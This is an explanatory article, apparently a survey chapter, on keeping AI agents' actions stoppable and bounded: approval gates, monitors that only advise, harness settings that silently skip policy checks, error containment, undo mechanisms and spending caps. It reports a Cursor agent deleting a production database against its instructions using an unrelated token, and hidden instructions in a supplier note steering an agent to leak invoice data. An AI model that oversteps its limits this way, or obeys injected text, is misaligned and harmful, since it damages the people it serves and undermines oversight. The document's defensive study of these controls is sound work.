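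Whenever a model issued the calls in parallel, the action bypassed the approval gate. This is not very surprising, because the test workflow always placed the action on a branch parallel to the gate, and Khan accepts that the mechanism predicts this result. Models vary in how often they issue calls in parallel.

They seldom did so on tasks that Khan had not written. On τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service work for shops and airlines, GPT-4o and a Claude model produced 431 turns with tool calls. Of the 71 turns that contained an action, none also contained a lookup. GPT-4o issued two or more actions together in 9 of its 52 turns with actions, and the Claude model never did. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time, so the gap seldom appears in everyday use.

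It opens when a task calls for two independent actions. Khan chose five tasks of this kind, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and GPT-4o issued both actions at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are not unusual. The reference solutions for τ-bench need at least two actions in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

Khan also found 13 public bug reports of stops that had failed. Five concerned parallel approval requests, but no user reported an action that took effect during an approval pause. Users may not notice such an action, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Newer models have since surpassed all those tested, and a newer model that issues more actions in parallel would trigger the failure more often.

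### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that must release each action before it takes effect. A wrapper around each tool sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a name for the action (such as "refund for order 4417") and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already released the same action in that run. It holds an action that needs approval until a person decides, and releases everything else.

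In the refund example, the payment node would submit the refund in step 3 and SoundGate would hold it, so the supervisor's rejection would come in time to stop it. Lookups and other branches would continue, because SoundGate holds only the action. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action escaped. SoundGate also blocked every type of failure the earlier tests had found in the six frameworks.

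To test whether SoundGate obstructs legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail tasks with automatic approval. SoundGate released all 20 actions the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in tasks that took 30 to 40 seconds. The delay is about 10 milliseconds if SoundGate saves each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase it.

Twenty actions are too few to rule out occasional false refusals, and the way actions are named is likely to cause some. If the name contains only the order number, SoundGate will refuse a legitimate second refund on the same order in the same run. If the wrapper creates a new name for each attempt, SoundGate can't recognise a repeat.

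Even rules this short are easy to get wrong. Randomised tests exposed a bug that could have released a held action twice, and a systematic check of the rules' possible states found another bug.

SoundGate also adds a point of failure. If it goes down, the tools won't run, and every agent that depends on it halts. An unanswered approval request blocks its action indefinitely unless the operator adds a timer that rejects the request. SoundGate can't recall an action it has released or correct an error that other agents have already used.

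Some teams might prefer to rebuild their agents on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that records every completed action. After an interruption, Temporal reads the recorded result instead of repeating the action, and Khan found no duplicates when testing it. But a parallel action still took effect while the workflow waited for approval, and an action still took effect after a timeout. Cancellation worked only for a tool that regularly checked in with Temporal. Khan does not count the parallel action as a broken promise, because Temporal's documentation doesn't imply that an approval request pauses parallel branches. SoundGate's wrapper held the parallel action on Temporal too.

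Khan argues that a system with parallel branches has only three options when one branch needs approval. It can make the other branches wait and lose the benefit of running in parallel, it can let their actions run before the decision is made, or it can send every action through a gate that checks for a pending decision. A framework could include such a gate itself. Khan puts it outside so that one gate can serve several frameworks without relying on their makers to fix them. This also makes the gate somewhat independent of the frameworks' faults.

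### Keeping every action behind the gate

SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, because an unwrapped tool can act without SoundGate's approval. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python, and most of the work is finding every tool in a large codebase that can change something. A program that scans the code can flag unwrapped tools, but it misses some. A stronger safeguard is to have the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error at its first attempt to connect, instead of quietly sending a payment. Actions that need no network, such as writing to a shared file, require a separate restriction.

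Complete mediation can also lapse later, without any change to the code. Xia and colleagues studied harnesses, the programs that run coding agents and pass their tool calls through safety plugins. DeepSeek Harness sends each call to the plugins in the order they registered, until one answers. The researchers installed a policy plugin that blocks forbidden edits and an approval plugin that asks a person. With the policy plugin first, it checked the edit they tried.

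They then switched the policy plugin from observing to enforcing, following its documentation. This registered the plugin again, now behind the approval plugin, so when a person approved a forbidden edit, it went through without a policy check. The switch had stopped enforcement for edits, but both plugins still showed as active and the software gave no warning. Turning the approval plugin off and on again restored the original order, but only until the next switch.

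In another harness, OpenCode, a person's choice of "always allow" had a similar effect. The policy reviewer checked only requests that still needed approval, so the saved permission let later edits skip review. The next forbidden edit went through in all four tests. In Deep Agents, a tool call went ahead after a person had rejected it, because one route to the tools bypassed the component that applies the person's answer.

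Xia and colleagues picked their cases to cover different designs, and DeepSeek Harness was still a preview release, so the results do not show how common such lapses are. An operator can easily test for one after each change of settings by submitting a harmless action that the policy forbids and looking for the policy's decision in the log. Good work from the agent does not show that the check is running. In one programming task, the finished code passed all 390 tests whether or not the policy plugin had checked the edits.

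### Checks that advise and checks that halt

A safety check may cover every action an agent takes and still stop none of them. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* examined five agent designs, including LangChain and AutoGen, and all five treat a safety check's warning only as advice. The paper calculates the probability of a halt as p_d × p_e, where p_d is the probability that a check detects a fault and p_e is the probability that the agent then halts. If p_e is zero, raising p_d from 90 to 99 percent adds more faults to the log, but the agent still never halts.

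One added condition in the code makes the objection binding. With each of five models, the binding check wrongly halted at most one of 50 harmless tasks. An operator can limit the harm from these false halts by holding only the flagged action for review and letting the rest of the run continue.

A check that can stop an agent can also come too late. In its SDK documentation, OpenAI says that checks on a user's input run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used tools when a check trips. Developers can make the agent wait for the check, which is usually worth the delay if the agent can move money.

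### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. High-risk uses include credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients and safety components in the power supply. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

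These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI in machinery will follow separate rules, due by 2 August 2028.

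Article 14 does not define when a system has halted or forbid actions from taking effect after a stop. A developer could connect the stop button to a framework's cancel function, and a payment could still go out after someone pressed the button. In practice, the power to reverse an output also ends at the commit point.

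## Containing an error that other agents have already used

A gate like SoundGate can block a stopped agent's actions, but other agents may already have read that agent's output. They can keep using the error without exceeding their own permissions. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in groups of cooperating agents and fitted a model to its spread. In the fitted model, 82 to 100 percent of the agents ended up relying on the claim, depending on which agents could read whose output. In each round, an agent that had adopted the claim had at most a 2.5 percent chance of dropping it.

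An operator who stops only the faulty agent leaves other agents running that have already read its output. Stopping every agent avoids this but destroys work the error hasn't affected, and the halt may not last. After OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had built before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, new agents built another within two days.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to identify which agents have used the bad output, then stop only those agents or only their harmful actions.

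### How Airlock traces an error

Airlock runs on top of EdgeCitadel, software that starts agents and carries everything they send each other. Each host machine has a supervising program that holds the passwords and device credentials, so an agent has to go through that program to send a message or operate a device. Containment takes four steps, and the first two happen before anything goes wrong.

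1. **Narrow the permissions.** When an agent hands part of its task to another, the second agent gets only the permissions that its parent holds for the task and that the administrator allows it: Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent). A parent that may only switch lamps can't pass on the power to make payments.
2. **Record who read what.** The supervising programs log every output and every reader, and a central controller joins the logs into a graph. The graph also links successive turns of a conversation, because they share a memory. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock assumes that it used all of them.
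3. **Trace forward.** An alert names a faulty output. Any task that read it is tainted, and so is any task that read the output of a tainted task after the taint arrived. A task that read an earlier, correct version stays clean.
4. **Contain.** In the default mode, full quarantine, Airlock pauses every tainted task, blocks its outgoing actions and holds whatever it has produced.

### The minimum cut

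Full quarantine also stops a tainted agent's harmless work. Airlock's other mode looks for the least disruptive set of switches that separates the tainted work from the actions the operator wants to protect. A switch might pause a task, withdraw one permission or hold one message. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects two points in a network.

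A switch is useless if it takes effect after the harmful action, so Airlock counts only the links that each switch can close in time:

R*(a) = {e in R(a) : t_now + β + L(a) < d(e)}

Here R(a) is the set of links that switch a closes, and d(e) is the earliest moment at which something could pass along link e. L(a) is the time allowed for the command to reach the switch, 0.4 seconds by default, and β is 0.05 seconds for planning. Airlock then chooses a set of switches C:

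minimise Σ c(a) over a in C, so that no path leads from tainted work to a protected action once the links in R*(a) are gone for every a in C

The penalty c(a) estimates how much healthy work switch a would stop. Withdrawing the lamp permission should take effect within 0.45 seconds, so it counts as stopping a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds but not one due in 0.3 seconds.

Such problems can be very slow to solve when one switch closes links in several places, as withdrawing a shared password does. Most of Airlock's switches affect a single task and nest inside one another, so pausing a task also blocks its device commands. When switches nest this way, a standard algorithm finds the exact answer in about 0.03 milliseconds.

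The agents keep working while the commands travel, so Airlock applies the cut and, if time is short, also places a broader temporary hold around the tainted work. It lifts these holds only after every machine has confirmed its switches and the controller has read each machine's log up to that point. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action can reach a protected target after this confirmation, provided the alert is right and every action goes through the supervising programs. Confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds in their main tests. The proof doesn't cover actions that commit between the alert and the confirmation.

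### The smart-home case

In a test by Zhan and colleagues, a planning agent gave a household assistant a device schedule at startup. The assistant answered a request every two seconds, and about 30 percent of the requests switched a desk lamp. A separate automation agent operated two other devices and never read the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule and raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted and the assistant had carried out 7 bad lamp commands. Another 13 such commands could still be prevented.

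The table gives averages over five runs, counted from the alert.

| Response | Bad lamp commands | Answers using the bad schedule | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty output at its source | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Cut off the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
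| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the source did not stop any of the 13 commands, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. Clearing a queue of pending commands would also have had little effect, because the assistant had not yet issued them. Stopping the team prevented the commands but also ended the assistant's service. Both Airlock modes prevented the commands and kept the unrelated automation running.

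But full quarantine did no better here than stopping the team. The minimum cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to use the lamp, so the assistant kept answering, but every answer drew on the corrupted schedule. I doubt many households would think this service worth saving. The cut let the answers continue because the operator had not listed them as protected and the cost estimate counted future replies as valuable, including tainted ones.

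When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the source worked best. It prevented every bad command and kept all 45 answers correct. In each Airlock mode, the hold took effect before the assistant's first read in only one run of five, and the average was 9 correct answers. An operator should therefore block a flagged output immediately, without waiting for the trace.

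### Wider results and limits

The full evaluation covers 1,832 testbed runs, 161 runs in a physical smart home and 24,266 simulation records. In the physical smart home, agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar that contained one corrupted booking. They ran on six combinations of models, some including Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The agent that read the bad booking accepted it in every run. After the alert, both Airlock modes stopped every wrong lamp command and announcement. When the bad booking had reached the top-level planner, full quarantine silenced the assistant, while the minimum cut let it answer five of six questions correctly, missing only the one about the affected room. This result supports the minimum cut much better than the desk lamp example does.

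Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the built-in controls of LangGraph and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. These tests used scripted workers instead of models.

| Control | Runs with no bad action after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
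| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The choice between Airlock's two modes mattered less than these medians suggest. Across 48 matched pairs of runs, the cut kept 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, which could be chance, and needed about twice as many control messages. It had a clear advantage only when the faulty agents were spawning new tasks as fast as the test allowed. In that case it kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54 percent. In simulations of spreading faults, the cut kept slightly less work than full quarantine. Full quarantine seems the sensible default, with the cut used for services where interruptions would do serious harm.

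Airlock starts its trace from whatever the alert names, so containment depends on the alert. In 36 runs the alert named only a later symptom of the fault. Airlock let bad actions through in nine of these runs, all in a workflow where the corrupt original plan had also fed other branches. Airlock also needs complete mediation, because an agent that passed information through an unlogged channel would break the trace. Zhan and colleagues tested only faults that do not adapt to evade Airlock.

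Delays are another weakness of Airlock. Control messages to the busiest machine took up to 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile, more than five times the planned allowance. With an artificial delay of four seconds, a version of the cut that ignored arrival times let a bad action through in one of 12 runs, while the version described here let none through. With 63 agents, the controller's copy of the logs fell roughly 30 to 90 seconds behind, and bad actions got through in 21 of 22 runs. Airlock never wrongly reported success in those runs, but for now it suits groups of about ten agents.

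Tracing can also stop too much, because the graph records what an agent read but not whether the agent relied on it. In a trial with three coding agents, outdated text reached a reviewer three times, and Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared message board as tainted. An agent that reads a bad document to fix it is also marked as tainted.

### Repairing an agent's memory

Airlock left two kinds of damage in the smart home: the seven lamp commands the assistant had already carried out, and the corrupted schedule in its memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the corrupted memory. Deleting only the faulty entry can leave copies of the error in the agent's later conclusions, while wiping the whole memory destroys valid entries.

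The method also follows a graph of what depended on what. It deletes the faulty entry, disables conclusions that rest on it and keeps any that have independent support. It then reruns only the steps needed for a new answer. On 150 test cases it produced a correct answer 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent for the best alternative, in which a language model decides what to repair. However, the error came back in 26.6 percent of cases when the agent used its repaired memory again, compared with 12.1 percent for the alternative. A correct answer straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the error is gone from memory. The method needs someone to identify the faulty entry first, and it can't reverse anything the agent did outside its own memory.

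### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that an operator can restore after a failure. Restoring it changes what the agent remembers but does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that LangGraph reruns every step after the chosen checkpoint, including tool calls. In the Airlock comparison, this repeated 25 outside actions.

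Payment services usually prevent duplicate payments by refusing a second request with the same reference number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show why this may fail with agents. Their agent sent $500 to a payee, crashed, and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It then generated a new reference number, so the simulated bank treated the second transfer as new and the payee received $1,000 in total. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without. Using ordinary code to derive the reference number from the order would prevent this failure.

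A restore can also revive an approval that the agent has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and an employee then restores the agent to an earlier state and has it use the same approval to delete another customer's data. Reusing the approval worked in both attempts when the server checked only its signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

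Undoing an action in the outside world takes another action, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a charge. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed pairing each step of a long database job with such a compensating action, and called the result a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its software logs every tool call and, if a task can't be finished, runs the compensating actions in reverse order, so that it undoes later steps before the steps they relied on.

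One test of RAC used an agent that had to book flights for three people, with the third booking rigged to fail. The agent was then supposed to cancel the first two. In three attempts, plain LangGraph never managed this and RAC managed it twice. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, neither managed it. Three attempts are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a stronger model may not make an agent reliable at undoing its actions.

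An undo process can run out of control, so compensating actions need their own limit. In one of these tests, SagaLLM, a 2025 system that has a language model plan the compensating actions, got stuck in a replanning loop. It ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before it stopped.

A reversal may also damage work done since. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer change it, and then restored the agent's saved copy, which erased the later work in all eight tests. Merging the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person. Cancelling a hotel booking may also disrupt another agent's plans, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this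 kind of coordination between agents as an open problem.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what it would take to undo them. They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use.

| Class | What undoing takes | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changes | 333 | Act freely |
| R1 | Restoring a saved state | 31 | Act, then report |
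| R2 | A further action at a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | Impossible | 115 | Never act alone |

By this count, 57 percent of the tools that change anything do something irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals. Most of the others moved to a less reversible class, so the true share may be higher. An action counts as R1 only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, an agent has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen the change. Deleting a message that a customer has read fails the last condition.

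The remaining option is to delay the commit point. *Atomix* (2026), by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, lets an agent make refundable bookings at once but holds its confirmation email until the whole task has succeeded. They tested this on 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task had failed or changed. Compensating actions alone let 400 through, because a sent email can't be undone, and restoring checkpoints let 200 through. Atomix let none through and still delivered all 500 valid emails. When they deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 invalid emails went out, so the protection depends on classifying tools correctly.

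Holding actions until the end also lets a system check the task as a whole. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak the password. The paper's system intercepted all 45 risky tasks of this kind before anything took effect, compared with 14 for adapted versions of existing defences.

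The drawback is that the agent has to continue without the real result. Atomix returns only a notice that the email is queued, which is enough unless the next step depends on the recipient's reply. Asking a person for approval takes time. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their gate would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per run.

Holding actions before release can still leave a task half done if it needs two of them. Suppose an agent has to send a payment to one company and a cancellation notice to another. Atomix releases them one after the other, and if the payment goes out and the notice then fails, it can't take the payment back. Preventing this would require both companies' systems to support a shared commit procedure, which most don't. Atomix stops and records which action went out and which failed, and a person has to sort out the rest.

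## Caps on how much an agent can do

Undoing an action, or holding it for approval, works only if someone recognises that the action is dangerous. A cap limits the damage even when nobody does. It can restrict the number, value or rate of an agent's actions, what they can reach, or whether their effects can be permanent. Each cap has to be in a system that the agent doesn't control, so that the agent can't change it.

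| Cap on | Example for a refund agent | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Count | At most 50 refunds per run | A gateway that every tool call passes through |
| Value | At most $200 per refund | The payment service, which sees the real amount |
| Rate | At most 10 refunds an hour | A gateway with one counter for all copies of the agent |
| Scope | Only orders from one shop | The permissions of the account or access key the agent uses |
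| Reversibility | No permanent deletion of records | The system that stores the records |

Developers often write such limits into the agent's prompt. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls this soft enforcement. It helps the agent plan its work around the actions it has left. Only hard enforcement caps the loss, because a separate program counts the actions and halts the agent at the limit, whatever the agent decides.

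In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), every model call and tool call goes through one gateway on a trusted machine. The gateway counts calls, time and the size of results separately, because a token limit would not restrict tool calls that use no model tokens. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes a remaining allowance from permission to act. For example, an agent with ten refunds left in its allowance still needs authority to issue each one.

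Scope caps are the easiest to put in the wrong place. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the command line, where the agent could do the same thing. Fifty-two reports, some of them among those 77, involved filters that read the text of a command. A filter that blocks the usual delete command does not block a line of Python that deletes the same file. A file system or database can refuse the deletion whatever command or code the agent uses.

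### The token bucket

The usual mechanism for a rate cap is the token bucket. (Its tokens are permits, unrelated to the tokens a language model reads and writes.) The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and an empty bucket blocks the next action. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most b tokens, and at most r × t more arrive during a period of length t, so:

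actions in time t ≤ b + r × t

Network engineers have long used the same bound for data traffic, as in Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* lists three ways to handle traffic over the limit: delay it, drop it or mark it. For a refund agent, this could mean queueing the refund, refusing it or passing it to a person.

The uncapped agent that wrongly issued two $50 refunds a second lost $66,000 in 11 minutes. With b = 20 and r = 10 an hour, it would issue at most 21 refunds in that time and lose $1,050. If nobody notices, the maximum rises to 260 refunds and $13,000 after a day, and 1,700 refunds and $85,000 after a week. A rate cap therefore gives staff time to react but doesn't limit the total loss, so the agent also needs a cap on the number or value of refunds.

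If a plain daily limit of 100 refunds resets at midnight, an agent can make 200 refunds in a few minutes around midnight. The token bucket has no such reset, but it lets the first 20 refunds go out at once. Aboul-Magd's slides combine it with a limit on peak rate. A minimum gap of ten seconds between refunds would spread those 20 over about three minutes, long enough for a breaker to trip.

### How permitted actions add up

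A cap of 50 refunds per run, each of at most $200, limits a run to $10,000. If a company starts 200 runs a day, its agents can still pay out $2 million a day without exceeding either limit. Operators therefore need caps per run, per agent, per day and across all agents. A daily cap of $100,000 across all agents would limit the day's refunds to that amount, however many runs there are.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000 under its own rate limit, and the company could tolerate losing $250,000 in a trading day. An alert about rising prices gave all the agents the same reason to buy. Every order was within its agent's limits, but the company's exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 simulated runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. Exposure stayed within the tolerance with 10 agents but reached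 48 times the tolerance with 1,000.

Mohammadi proposes a shared ledger that charges each order before its commit point. The charge is an estimate of what the company would lose after cancelling or reselling whatever it could, set high enough to cover 95 percent of cases. In the simulation it came to 52 percent of the price. A trusted program keeps running totals of these charges for the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuses any order that would push a total over its budget. A typical $15,000 order uses $7,800 of budget, so $250,000 covers about 32 of them. The average loss was only 25 percent of the price, so 32 orders would lose about $120,000, or 48 percent of the tolerance. The simulated losses settled at that level and never exceeded the tolerance.

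A circuit breaker did worse, even though it halted all the agents once observed losses reached the tolerance. Losses exceeded the tolerance by 3 percent when they were observed instantly. When observation lagged by the length of the buying rush, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, because the orders had already passed their commit point. An attacker also defeated the separate caps by splitting a large transfer into small ones, and moved the full $1.5 million. The ledger let through only $459,000, no matter how small the transfers were.

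The ledger can limit losses only if its charges are accurate. When Mohammadi had the price shock also cut the share of money recovered from 75 to 25 percent, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs while the ledger showed nothing wrong. The simulation also had to assume that agents would react alike. Recorded runs from a public security benchmark support this assumption, since a single planted instruction led an average of 84 percent of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action.

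A cap on a shared total must also hold when two agents use it at once. If both read that one refund remains, both may issue it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with agents drawing on one spending budget. The agents overspent in all 30 trials with an ordinary counter, but never with a counter that made each agent wait its turn. Khan also found the same fault in 11 public reports.

Caps on an agent's running totals miss some harmful actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both on the approved list, and one email is within any sensible cap.

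Asking a person for approval is a weak defence against this. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, people shown an ordinary approval prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 32.5 percent with a full log of earlier steps and to 24.2 percent with a sentence stating the combined effect, although the difference between those two could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89 percent of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut the share of violations that one agent completed from 43.3 to 5 percent. Like this monitor, Cordon's check on the leaked password evaluates the steps together.

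### Budgets for a whole run

A single run can use up several things at once. In a survey of agents that operate computer networks, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write an agent's budget as four limits:

B = (B_tool, B_tok, B_time, B_risk)

The first three are running totals. The cost of all tool calls must stay within B_tool, the tokens the model reads and writes within B_tok, and the elapsed time within B_time. The fourth applies to each change the agent wants to make:

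Pr(the change breaks a rule) ≤ B_risk

The rules for an agent include company policy and conditions that must always hold, such as keeping two networks separate. An agent diagnosing a slow server might get 40 tool calls, 200,000 tokens, 15 minutes and a risk limit of 1 percent. If it reaches its fortieth call without an answer, it stops and hands the evidence to an engineer. Before any change, a separate gate checks the agent's evidence and the estimated risk, and blocks the change if the evidence is too weak or the risk too high.

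Software can count an agent's calls, but it can only estimate risk. Bilal and colleagues say the estimate should come from tests on a stated set of incidents, with an independent judge of what counts as a violation, and that the limit itself can't come from the model. Like a per-run limit, a per-change limit doesn't cap the total, so a risk budget also needs a daily limit. If agents make 200 changes a day and each has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation that day is 87 percent.

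For the budget to guarantee that a run ends, every pass through the agent's loop must use some of it. An agent that keeps producing empty plans makes no tool calls, so a limit on tool calls alone would never stop it. The survey's procedure is a proposal, and none of the 13 working systems that Bilal and colleagues reviewed had tested the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and reversing it.

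Software learns what a model call cost only after the call ends, so an agent whose token budget is checked between calls can overspend by one call. Khan's tool avoids this by reserving a worst-case amount before each call and returning what is left. By default, it reserves four to six times the actual cost, so a 50-cent call needs $2 to $3 of unspent budget, and the agent may have to stop while it still has money. Reasoning models can exceed even the reservation, because providers charge for hidden tokens that the usual limit on output doesn't cover.

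### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder wrote on X on 25 April 2026 that an agent had deleted the company's database the day before (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it came across a login credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.

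The agent sent one request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database the rental firms were using. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

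The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked why it had run the deletion anyway, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the instruction didn't stop the deletion.

Railway gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. The request also made the backups look unavailable. Railway keeps further backups off site and recovered all the data, which Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post reproduced by Tom's Hardware (2026). Halamish and Tokarev's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), a later study by the security company Cyera, says some data was lost for good, but Leib's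 *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that both Crane and Railway say it was restored.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says a token could be limited to a workspace or a project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious.

The agent made only one destructive call, so neither a count limit of one nor a rate limit would have stopped it. A value cap would not have helped either, because a deletion has no price to check. In the inequality, N was 1 and s was the company's entire database, so only a control that reduced s could have limited the loss.

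The request would have failed with a token restricted to staging, but it might still have succeeded with a narrower token for the production web domains. Abdelwahab describes account, workspace and project tokens as differing in how much they can access, and he mentions no limit on which operations they allow. Crane asks for tokens to be limited by operation as well, which would have let this token change domains and nothing else.

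To limit irreversible actions, Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through its API now also wait 48 hours before becoming permanent. The delay protects against human mistakes too. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The delay is a drawback when a company needs to delete data quickly, for example after storing customers' details by mistake.

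### Larger samples of damage by agents

PocketOS is one well-documented case, and several groups have collected many more. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to find reports, compare each with its most detailed source and label the cause. The comparison led to corrections in 76 of 253 records. One of the researchers also read 30 incidents and agreed with the attacker and cause labels in all of them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) used human labellers, and a second person checked every record, though they could see the first person's labels.

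Halamish and Tokarev sorted their records by prompting Claude, then reviewed the results by hand. Their counts need some caution because their three published incident categories add up to 218, which matches neither of their two totals. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) also has a commercial purpose, since it promotes Agent Guardian, a product the company launched that year.

| Collection | Cases | Findings | What the researchers or their hosts offer |
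|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 199 incidents, 72 with real-world harm | 62 of the 72 involved no attacker; 32 destroyed data | A free set of tests |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records | 92 failures involved no attacker; 87 of these did real harm | A catalogue on the website of Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 344 verified incidents from 7,246 records | 188 involved no attacker; 65 were deletions | Cyera's Agent Guardian |
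| Zhong and colleagues | 290 reports of file misuse | 42% of the harm reached beyond the project; 40% of cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable | A free file system that holds changes for review |
| Khan | 63 cases of overspending | The cases came from 21 software projects | A free budgeting tool |

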